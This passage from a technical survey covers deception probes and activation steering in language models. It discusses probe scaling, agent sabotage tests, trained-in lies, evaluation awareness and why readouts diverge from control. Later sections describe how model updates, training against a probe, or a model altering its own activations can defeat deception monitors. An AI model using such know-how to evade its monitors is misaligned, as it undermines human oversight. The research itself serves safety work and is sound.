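Token position matters as well as layer. Boxo and colleagues got better results from the last token of an argument than from combining all its tokens. The last token is the only one whose activations can contain information from the whole argument.

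For probes that read the answer to a follow-up question, such as Did-You-Lie, results also depend on the question's wording, especially in small models. Cooney and colleagues found a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on prompted lies when they asked whether the model had lied, and 0.79 when they asked whether it had been honest or truthful. In the sabotage tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters. A small model may not interpret a vague question well enough to compute the answer that the probe is meant to read.

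A late layer at the position just before an answer is also a risky place for a lie detector. The vector there is used to predict the next token, so it will largely encode the answer. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then accepted 41 to 89 per cent of falsehoods that people believed at the time, up from 3 to 6 per cent without the persona. A truth probe at the answer position correlated with the models' answers at 0.82 to 0.94. But removing the direction it used undid only 1 to 18 per cent of the persona's effect, so the probe captured little of what caused the answers.

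### Accuracy rises with model size

Boxo and colleagues tested probes on six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two DeepSeek versions trained to reason. The probes were close to chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70 to 80 per cent accurate on ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion. Of the two reasoning models, only the one with 7 billion parameters had a probe that was over 90 per cent accurate. The probe on the other, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed below 70 per cent.

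They also counted how many directions carry the signal. After fitting a probe with weights $w$, they removed its direction from every activation,

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

then fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. It took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

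A single representation of deception can produce several directions that probes can use, so the count does not mean that the larger models have 100 separate representations. In the toy example from the first section, falsehood changes only one entry of the activation, and the best probe has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the sum of the two entries, which is 0, 4 and 8 for the true statements and 2, 6 and 10 for the false ones. A second probe can use this sum to rank six of the nine true-false pairs correctly. Falsehood can be read from both directions because the first probe's weights partly served to cancel the effect of length. The count does show that erasing one direction would leave many others for another probe to find.

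Cooney and colleagues made the widest comparison of models, testing their four detectors on prompted lies by 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Balanced accuracy tended to rise with a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors and was statistically significant for all four.

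The trend reflects model capability more than size. Llama 3.3 70B ranks lower on the capability index than a Qwen 3.5 model with 2 billion parameters that reasons before answering. A rank correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy improves from one model to the next. Part of the trend could also come from thresholds that carry over better in more capable models.

Probes trained on FIBS follow the same pattern. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested nine models on sabotage by agents, and every probe did much worse on the smallest model in each family. Almost every probe improved with model size within the Qwen and Nemotron families. In November 2026, FAR.AI followed this with *SynthDeception*, a dataset of realistic but wholly synthetic agent scenarios from many domains. *SynthDeception* measures how FIBS probes perform on these scenarios as models scale, which extends the question beyond a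 few established sabotage tests. It also tests how well probes trained on the new scenarios detect deception and sabotage.

Probe performance that improves with model size on one dataset may not reflect a general signal. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a LessWrong post, reports that AUROC on held-out examples from a probe's own dataset rose from 0.863 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.936 for an 8-billion-parameter one. But across 30 tests on datasets the probes had not been fitted on, the average AUROC was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. The larger models may have made each dataset's peculiarities easier for probes to detect.

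*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* used linear probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that test awareness grew with size as a power law. The same doubt applies here, because larger models are presumably also better at recognising the format of a benchmark, and Devbunova's results show that a probe meant to detect whether a prompt is a test can easily respond to its format instead.

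### Three explanations for the rise

Larger models may represent deception more clearly, but two other explanations predict the same curve. The first explanation matters most for safety because it implies that detection will get easier as models get stronger.

Larger models are better at lying when asked to, which makes the labels more accurate. When Boxo and colleagues asked for deceptive arguments, a judge classified 66.5 per cent of those from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as deceptive, and 79.2 per cent of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. They filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, but they checked only the text, not what the model knew, so some of a small model's "deceptive" arguments may be honest mistakes. Cooney and colleagues avoided most of this problem by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

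The other is width. Larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which Boxo and colleagues consider a key factor. Suppose deception shifts every entry of the vector by the same small amount, and each entry has independent noise. The distance between the classes along the best linear probe is then proportional to the square root of the number of entries. Qwen 2.5 has 1,536 entries at 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 at 14 billion. A probe that was 65 per cent accurate on the smaller model would be 76 per cent accurate on the larger one, even though no single entry had become more informative.

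Width can't fully explain the rise. The ordinary and reasoning models with 7 billion parameters have vectors of the same length, but the probe was about 10 points more accurate on the reasoning model. Two of Cooney and colleagues' detectors, the judge and the one based on unrelated questions, also improved with capability, although neither uses activations. Some of the rise must therefore come from the lies or from how the models behave when they lie.

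A better test would compare models of equal width but different capability on the same transcripts, limited to facts that every model reliably gets right without pressure to lie. If probes still did better on the more capable models, neither width nor better acting could explain the difference. Also testing the probes on each model's own lies would show how much they gain from cleaner labels, and comparing equally capable models of different widths would isolate the effect of width. Using a random matrix to reduce all the vectors to the same number of dimensions would be easier, but it would unfairly weaken the signal in a wide model that kept it in a single direction.

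The FIBS study partly isolates the effect of model size. It trained the probes for every model on the same transcripts. Activation vectors have 4,096 entries in both Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-397B, and 3,072 in the 122-billion-parameter model, so width does not explain an improvement from the smallest of these models to the largest. But each agent generated its own sabotage episodes for the test, and a stronger agent may sabotage its task in a way that is easier to recognise.

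Hollinsworth and colleagues' other test uses a hint to make a model switch its answer, and checks each model's belief separately. The axial probe was close to perfect from Qwen3.5-9B upwards and weakest on the two models that use the fewest parameters per token. The models' self-reports, measured from output probabilities, followed the same pattern. This suggests that the larger models were more consistently aware of having changed their answer, not just that their activations were easier to read.

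### Why no curve covers trained lies

All of these curves use lies that come from a prompt, a hint or an instruction to sabotage. A curve for lies trained into a model would need a model organism at every size, and a separate check that each organism holds the belief it denies. The organisms in Cooney and colleagues' study and the FIBS study all have 27 billion parameters, and Cooney and colleagues dropped another because it did not lie consistently enough.

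Even with more organisms, the labels would again be a problem, because some denials labeled as lies might not be real lies. The same training recipe made the hidden belief about the user's gender carry over to new tasks more often in Qwen 3.6 than in Qwen 3.5. If beliefs also take hold more often in larger models, probe accuracy would rise with size only because more of the denials were real lies. Researchers would have to match the organisms on how firmly they hold the belief before comparing them.

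Political questions are the closest substitute, because the false answers come from developers' training rather than a researcher's prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested six models of different sizes on these questions. The probes were nearly perfect on all but the smallest model, which leaves almost no room for a trend with size. The larger Qwen models also gave fewer false answers.

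## Why a readable state may not be steerable

The fifth premise is that acting on a readout changes the model's behaviour as intended. Control theory gives no reason to expect that a direction which reveals a property also controls it, because observability depends on the sensors and controllability on the inputs. Many steering experiments nevertheless rely on the assumption that it does. In experiments published in 2026, only reading worked in some language models and only steering worked in others.

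### Inputs and targets

A system is controllable in Kalman's sense if inputs can bring it to any chosen state. A developer can give a language model prompts or vectors added to its activations, and may want to set either the activations or the model's behaviour.

| Input | Effect on activations | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Can produce only a finite set of points, one for each prompt that fits in the context window | Depends on the model and the task |
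| Added vectors | Can produce any value at the layer and position where the vector goes in | Depends on what later layers do with the altered activations |

A developer can change an activation $h$ into any other value $h^*$ by adding $h^* - h$. This is rarely useful by itself. Replacing all the residual-stream vectors with those from another text, as Qasim and colleagues did, only makes the model respond to that text instead. Kalman's definition of controllability does not require changes to be selective, but a developer usually wants to change one thing about an answer, such as whether it is honest, and leave the rest alone.

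### What prompts can reach

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, measure how far prompts can control behaviour. They treat a conversation as a control system in which the state is the text, the inputs are the user's messages, and a fixed function $h$ scores each reply, for example for formality on a scale from 0 to 1. The *reachable set* from an opening $x_0$ contains every score that some sequence of messages can produce after $t$ turns:

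$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, t) = \{\, y : h(x_t) = y \text{ for some inputs } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \,\}$$

The model is controllable on a range of scores if it can reach every score in the range from every opening. A looser definition requires this only for a share $1 - \alpha$ of openings.

Nobody can try every message, so Cheng and colleagues sample them. They divide the scores into $N$ bins. If a bin comes up with a probability of at least $p$ on each try, the chance that $m$ tries all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one such bin is then at most $N(1-p)^m$, and keeping this below $\delta$ requires

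$$m \geq \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With ten bins and $p = \delta = 0.05$, that means 104 tries for each opening. The bound holds for any model because the argument doesn't depend on how the model works.

In one experiment, three small models had to write stories with a given level of formality. After each attempt, the user told the model the score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, no model could reach the whole range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so from at least 90 per cent of openings, but SmolLM3-3B could not.

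A score counts as reachable even if the user asked for a different one, so a controllable model may still miss the requested score. Without examples, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. The models also often overshot after feedback.

The guarantees cover only the chosen kinds of message, scoring function and openings. Unusual prompts, which matter most for harmful behaviour, might produce scores that ordinary requests never do.

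### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering can put a model into states that prompts cannot. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, April 2026) proves that, with probability 1, the activation a steering vector produces on one prompt does not match the activation of any prompt without steering. The proof applies Nikolaou and colleagues' argument to the distance between the steered and unsteered activations.

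The theorem covers random vectors and differences of means. Someone could design a vector that forces a match at one position, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next. Like the earlier theorem, this one assumes exact real numbers and random initial weights.

The theorem also only rules out exact matches. Prompts produce isolated points in activation space, so even a random nudge too small to affect the output would almost surely move the activations to a point that no prompt produces. The theorem alone therefore does not show that steered models are in an abnormal condition.

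The paper's experiments are better evidence of that. On three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, Mishra and colleagues applied SIPIT, the algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, to steered runs. It failed at the first token every time. When they instead took the closest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced unsteered answers. They also put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour in the prompt. With enough examples, the models began to behave similarly, but their activations moved further from the steered ones. Steering and prompting apparently produce similar behaviour in different ways.

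This complicates attempts to test models by steering them. According to Mishra and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but that steering against test awareness raised the rate, to 8 per cent in one trial. The model may behave worse when it lacks test awareness. But the vector may also have caused unsafe responses by creating a state that no real conversation would produce. The natural control is to steer with vectors of the same size that are unrelated to tests.

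Checking with a probe that awareness has fallen would not settle the matter, because subtracting a probe's direction lowers its score by arithmetic alone.

### Directions that both read and steer

Refusal is the best-known case in which the same direction can be used both to read a model's state and to steer it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt, and that removing this direction from a chat model's activations stops the model from refusing. However, Zhong and Li (2026) found that refusal in a Qwen and a Llama model also depends on a direction for a compliant persona (*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*).

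Output format is an even clearer case. When asked for JSON, Google's Gemma 2 2B always wraps its answer in a code fence (a line of three backticks before and after). In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) subtracted the unembedding matrix's row for the fence from its row for an opening brace, which gave a direction that separates fenced from unfenced answers. Adding this direction in the last six layers removed the fence from every answer, although the added vector was only 0.6 per cent as long as the activation. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

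This case is easy because, unlike deception, the behaviour is a choice between two fixed tokens. The model computes the two logits from those same rows of the unembedding matrix, so adding their difference to the activations just before the output raises one logit relative to the other almost by definition.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used one set of vectors to monitor and steer many concepts. At each layer, they fitted a nonlinear predictor $f$ of a concept from activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and computed

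$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^{\mathsf T}$$

The top eigenvector of $M$ is the direction the predictor is most sensitive to on average. To detect a concept, they measured activations along these vectors at every layer and combined the results. To steer, they added the vectors at every layer and position, with a strength chosen for each concept and model.

Their detector was 93.8 per cent accurate with Llama 3.1 8B on a benchmark of made-up answers, compared with 65.2 per cent for GPT-4o as a judge. They also steered models towards Shakespearean English, particular programming languages and dishonesty.

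The matrix $M$ has the same form as the observability Gramian for a layer, but it uses the predictor's derivatives instead of the language model's. It therefore identifies the directions the detector relies on. Each concept needs a separate test to determine whether the language model relies on the same directions.

### A perfect detector that steers poorly

Galeone and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things (AUROC of 1). The probe was probably not just detecting strange names, since one attention head also separated obscure real things from famous ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

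The researchers built two directions from rows of the unembedding matrix to compare reading with steering. The detection direction is the average row for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones, such as "The". The refusal direction contrasts words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes" in the same way. The angle between the two directions was 83 degrees (a cosine of 0.12), so they were nearly perpendicular.

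The cosine between the detection and refusal directions is 0.12, so pushing the activation one unit along the detection direction moves it only 0.12 units along the refusal direction. Moving it one full unit that way takes a push of about 8.3 units (1/0.12), and almost all of that push is perpendicular to the refusal direction.

The difference-of-means direction, which also separated the questions perfectly, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Moving the activation 17 units along the difference-of-means direction would therefore shift it about one unit opposite to the refusal direction. This comparison did not include the probe's own weights.

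The steering results were consistent with these angles. Steering strongly along the detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent, while steering along the difference of means increased them.

Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, raising the cosine between them from 0.12 to 0.37. With the rotated direction, refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for more plausible ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused only 1 of 55 questions about real things. However, this test did not include the unrotated direction. In a smaller test with 20 invented things, the model refused 17 times with the unrotated direction and 18 times with the rotated one, so the rotation may have contributed little.

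Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between the detection and steering directions does not predict whether steering will work. For output format, a difference of means is also nearly perpendicular to the direction that steers, yet steering worked every time. Gemma 2 9B has nearly the same cosine as the smaller Gemma, 0.13, but resisted the same intervention. The detection direction is also not unique, because the two directions that separated real from invented things had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other.

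They still regard the cosine as a stable sign of the gap, because it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and was 0.12 both before and after instruction training. The words they chose to define the two directions may explain much of this. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", but they have opposite effects on "It". If the rows for different words were unrelated and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

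The format and refusal directions did differ in how accurately they detect things. The format direction detects format almost perfectly, while the refusal direction detects invented things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Detection accuracy might be a better guide to steerability than the angle, but the evidence covers only two behaviours.

### The best probe is not the best steering vector

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, found a similar gap in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The model had to start each step of a maths problem with a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Code", and a "Code" step called a tool. To distinguish the two kinds of step, they fitted several directions to the activations at the marker that opens a heading. They then scaled the directions to equal length and added each one to the activations to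 discourage tool calls.

| Direction | AUROC for the type of step | Tool calls per question after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Difference of means, rescaled by each entry's spread | 0.961 | 0.405 |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe fitted on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

The comparison has no figure for the unsteered model, so the random direction is the best baseline. Compared with that baseline, steering with the difference of means removed 1.45 calls per question, while steering with the perfect probe removed only 0.45.

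The toy example from the first section suggests why a readable state may not be steerable. Adding that probe's weights, (1, −1), to an activation puts half of the change's squared length in the entry that only cancels a nuisance. A difference of means can also mislead, as it did with the invented things, but it includes every average difference between the classes, and the model may use some of them.

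Steering can also have unwanted effects. In the main experiment on the same model, steering with the difference of means reduced tool calls on maths problems from 3.53 to 0.82 per question, and accuracy fell from 67.5 to 63.2 per cent. On questions that need up-to-date information, calls fell only from 2.08 to 1.90, but accuracy fell from 63 to 49 per cent.

### Errors, risk and personas

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested whether steering could correct wrong answers to medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually gets right. A probe distinguished these mistakes from other mistakes with a balanced accuracy of 0.62. None of 29 ways of steering noticeably improved accuracy on 1,273 questions, although the same code successfully steered refusal. About 88 per cent of the direction for these mistakes coincided with a general direction for correct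 versus incorrect answers, and steering along that direction reduced accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

Liu concludes that the signal overlaps with computation the model needs to produce any answer. Timing may also have contributed, because the probe read the last token of the finished answer. At the end of the prompt, a probe was only 54 per cent accurate, against 50 for guessing, so there was little signal to correct when the model started writing.

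In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the distinction between paper and realized gains and losses, which affects how much risk people take. In Gemma 3 4B, a difference of mean activations separated the two kinds of prompt, including new prompts written by another model. They then asked Gemma to choose a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. Steering towards "realized" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength, and steering the opposite way raised it by 12. The median change was zero at every strength.

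*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four open models, the steering directions that change what a model says about its risk-taking are largely separate from those that change how it behaves. If the same holds for honesty, steering a model to describe itself as honest might not change its behavior.

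Researchers can also test a direction by removing it. Ghosh removed the truth directions from models that were answering as a scholar from 1500, and this reduced the persona's effect on their answers by only 0 to 13 per cent. If a persona raised a model's acceptance of old falsehoods from 5 to 65 per cent, for example, removing the directions would bring it down to 57 per cent at best.

A steering vector may also work less well when the model leaves its default role as an assistant. Researchers usually derive these vectors from a model in that role, and *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait differently under different personas.

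### Steering without decoding

In other cases, steering works even though the readout fails. A *function vector* is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding it to a new prompt's activations often makes the model do the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

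He tested whether the right answer could be read from activations by applying each model's unembedding matrix to activations from unsteered runs and checking whether the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any layer. He counted steering or reading as successful if it worked on more than 10 per cent of examples. Steering succeeded and reading failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, while the reverse happened in only 3.

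A small neural network could decode the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, so the information was sometimes present in a form that the unembedding matrix could not extract. In the other 5, Nadaf could not decode the answer with any of the readouts tried.

The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. This suggests that a function vector acts like an instruction that later layers use to work out the answer. A readout of the answer would then miss the instruction. In the Llama and Gemma models, successful steering in these cases also barely changed what the unembedding matrix showed at intermediate layers, so a monitor based on that matrix might not detect the steering.

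### Why reading and steering come apart

A little calculus shows why a good probe can be a poor steering vector. Let $w$ be the probe's weights, and let $g$ be the derivative of some measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds of refusing, with respect to the activation. A small push $\alpha w$ always shifts the probe's score, but the change in behaviour is

$$\Delta\,\text{behaviour} \approx \alpha\, g \cdot w$$

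Fitting a probe determines $w$ from the labelled examples and never uses $g$, which the later layers determine. The probe can therefore be perfectly accurate even if $g \cdot w$ is zero or has the wrong sign.

A readable state may not be steerable because it correlates with behaviour without affecting it. In Walsh and Barkett's data, prompts that scored one standard deviation higher on the "realized" direction had wagers 84 francs larger. But the score mostly tracked other features of the prompts, such as the subject and the amount of money. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for these, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant.

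Redundant copies can also make a readable state hard to steer. Suppose three entries of an activation each hold +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and a later layer uses the majority value. A probe can read the truth perfectly from any one entry, but erasing or reversing that entry leaves the majority unchanged. Reversing all three would reverse the behaviour. Boxo and colleagues could still detect deception after removing dozens of directions, so real models may have this kind of redundancy. Ghosh's result therefore does not prove that the models ignored what they represented as true, since information outside the removed directions could still have affected the answers.

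Later layers can also be insensitive to a change in the activations, or reverse it. At the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, the part of the activation outside Galeone and colleagues' detection direction was typically about 12 times as large as the part along it. For the question about Norlandia, the model assigned a probability of about 99 per cent to the token "Nor", the start of the name, and removing the detection component hardly changed that probability. Liu cites 2026 work in which McKenzie and colleagues identified model circuits that counteract steering.

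If adding a direction to a model's activations changes its behaviour, the direction can influence the model, though the model may not normally use it. If removing the direction changes behaviour more than removing random directions does, the model probably uses it. A removal that has no effect is ambiguous, because the model may have other copies of the same information.

### Where the four-way split fits

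Kalman's division of a system into four parts gives a rough map of these cases.

| | Readout succeeds | Readout fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering succeeds** | Output format, refusal, tool calls | Ten of Nadaf's function-vector cases |
| **Steering fails** | Mistakes on medical questions, paper versus realized gains | No clear case, since neither method would reveal one |

The result for invented things falls between the two rows on the left, because steering recovered only some of the missing refusals. Ghosh's persona study is not in the table because it tested removing a direction rather than steering with one.

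A failed steering experiment rules out only the vectors that someone tried, unlike the rank test for a linear system, which rules out every possible input. A better vector may still exist. If Chen and colleagues had tried only the probe's direction, for example, they would have greatly underestimated how far steering can reduce tool calls.

Anything that changes a model's output is observable from that output in Kalman's sense, so the function vectors do not strictly belong in the top-right cell. "Readout fails" means only that a particular readout did not recover the answer at the layers Nadaf examined.

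A readout also estimates a property, such as whether the model represents Norlandia as invented, while steering is meant to produce a behaviour, such as refusing to answer. Steering is closer to what control theorists call *output controllability*, the ability to bring a chosen output to any value by changing the inputs. The term fits only loosely, because a linear system's output controllability is the same at every state. In a transformer, $g$ changes with the prompt, so a steering vector that works in one conversation may fail in another.

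## States that a readout misses

Kalman's observability depends only on a system and its sensors. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that almost nothing in a transformer is unobservable in this strict sense, so it is more useful to ask what a particular reader misses. Four things define a reader: the activations it records, the functions it can apply to them, the labelled examples used to fit those functions, and the version of the model that produced the examples. A state is *unobservable for a reader* if the reader's readout does no better than chance on the cases that matter. This can happen for five reasons, and the first four have possible remedies.

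| Why the readout misses the state | Example | What could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not computed it yet | A decision that depends on reasoning still to be written | Reading at a later token |
| It is spread over tokens or layers, or encoded nonlinearly | A property that depends on a combination of two features | A readout that combines more activations, or multiplies them |
| Something else has the same label in the fitting data | The true bit and the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's ally trials | Labelled examples on which the two differ |
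| Later training moved it | A probe fitted before a model update | Refitting, realigning the activations or resetting the threshold |
| The model itself altered it | A concept that the model has orders not to think about | No established remedy |

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate some of these cases by trying increasingly powerful readouts. If an old probe fails but a linear probe refitted on the current model works, the property has moved. If linear probes fail but a nonlinear readout works, the property is still present in a nonlinear form. If every readout fails, the layer may no longer contain the property, though a better readout might still find it.

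### Not computed, or not decoded

If a model reaches a decision only while reasoning, there is no decision for a probe to read at the start, as the section on intent described. The probe's failure doesn't distinguish this case from one where the state exists in a form the probe can't decode.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used a probe in a task about which objects end up in which boxes. The probe scored 0.54 to 0.87 for the contents the text originally stated, but only 0.00 to 0.29 for the contents after later changes. Perhaps the model had not worked out the current contents at that position, or perhaps it had encoded them differently. If a model then answers correctly, it must have computed the contents somewhere, and a researcher can look for the first token at which a probe succeeds.

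### Spread out or nonlinear

A state that is too weak to detect at any single token can be easy to detect across many. Suppose a lie raises a probe's score at each of 100 tokens by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The AUROC at a single token would be 0.56. If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging all 100 scores would raise the AUROC to 0.92.

Averaging doesn't help when a state depends on a combination of features, like the two matching signs in the earlier example of usable information. The simplest case is the *exclusive-or* of two yes-or-no features, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Jayabahu points out that his secret-bit game contains an example. The true bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer, $a$, and the user's role, $r$, where 1 means a rival:

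| Trial | $r$ | $a$ | True bit | $a + r - 2ar$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe on these two features computes $w_1 a + w_2 r + b$. To classify all four trials correctly, it needs negative scores where the true bit is 0 and positive scores where it is 1:

$$b < 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b < 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0$$

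Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$, and adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. These inequalities contradict each other, so no such weights exist. A well-placed threshold can get three of the four trials right, but the AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights. The difference of means fails too, because both classes have the same average, (0.5, 0.5). A readout that can multiply the features gets every trial right, as the last column shows.

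In this example, the classes differ only in how the features vary together: $a$ and $r$ always match when the bit is 0 and always differ when it is 1. Fel and colleagues found information of this kind in an image model that classifies birds. Two methods for making the model ignore the background could leave traces of it in how the activations varied together, and a quadratic readout recovered those traces.

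The problem is less severe because language models often compute such combinations themselves. Jayabahu's mixed-fitted linear probe read the bit perfectly, so Gemma's activations must have contained more than these two features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites Marks's observation that directions for the exclusive-or of two features are common in real models.

Those directions create a different risk when the second feature is 0 in all the fitting data. The first feature and the exclusive-or then have identical labels, so a probe fitted on those data might follow either one. This is perfect aliasing again, so a more flexible readout won't fix it. In the toy network that *Compressed Computation* studies, the exclusive-or needed larger weights than the single feature, so the usual penalty on large weights would favour the single feature, which may be why probes generalise as well as they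 do.

### Moved by later training

A probe can also stop working because the model changes after the probe is fitted. Jayabahu reports that Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the average AUROC of probes outside their original domain fell to 0.376 across four models (standard deviation 0.261). The training had never used the probes' scores.

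The readout with an AUROC of 0.376 still ranks examples by something related to the property, since reversing its ranking gives 0.624. If the activations held no information about the property, the AUROC should be about 0.5. The low score therefore does not establish that the models had stopped representing the property or had learned to hide it. The cause may be perfect aliasing, as in Jayabahu's game, where the truth stayed readable even though the ally-fitted probe ranked it backwards. Jayabahu did not test whether this happened in Taufeeque and colleagues' models, and the large spread suggests that the cause may have varied.

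Refitting a probe helps distinguish a change in how a model represents a property from the loss of that property. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on code, using a task in which the model must recall which item in a list belongs to a given name. The accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining drop may have occurred because information was lost or became harder to extract linearly, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

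The representation that a probe reads can change quickly during training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector, restored their performance in all nine cases. Fitting the map required no labels, only activations from the old and new versions of the model on the same texts. A map that only rotated the activations recovered about half of the lost performance, so the representation had been stretched as well as rotated.

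A map of this kind cannot restore information that the new activations lack, so its success is good evidence of drift. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used the same idea in a much larger test, fitting probes for four properties, including harmful requests and private data, on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and then applying 12 kinds of update. Storing the weights at lower precision lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9 per cent of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent, depending on the method. In a targeted test, realigning the activations repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

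The damage varied a lot with the property being probed. Probes for private data had a large drop in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

Some probes still work after much heavier training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set.

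Geometry explains part of this. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the old direction still captures 87 per cent (the cosine of 30 degrees) of the distance between the classes. If the noise stayed the same, an AUROC of 0.98 would fall only to about 0.96. The probes on the reasoning models did even better than the geometry predicts. However, on a second test set they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sound harmful, so they were still responding partly to alarming language.

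After a model update, a probe's old threshold may no longer work even if its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and tested them across 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, while no AUROC in the main comparison changed by more than 0.0058. If harmless scores are normally distributed, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to cause this increase. Resetting the threshold requires only a stored set of harmless prompts.

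Shire and Kim note that Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, which is a lenient standard for a monitor that has to work at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. None of the studies by Duan, Tsatsos, and Shire and Kim included a deception probe, so it is still largely unknown how well deception probes survive an ordinary update.

Training that directly penalises a probe's score is riskier, because it optimises the model against the probe used to observe it. Fel and colleagues found that this training could move the probed concept, remove it from the layer or leave it encoded only nonlinearly, although refitted linear probes recovered it in most settings. The original probe remained largely reliable when training did not backpropagate through its score.

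### Altered by the model itself

All the failures so far could happen to a model with no influence over its own activations. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., August 2026) introduced the Activation Controllability Benchmark, which measures how much influence models have. A model copies a neutral sentence while following an instruction about an unrelated concept, such as to think about bread. To get a direction for each concept, the researchers take the activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for 99 unrelated words. They then measure how far the activations during copying lie along that direction.

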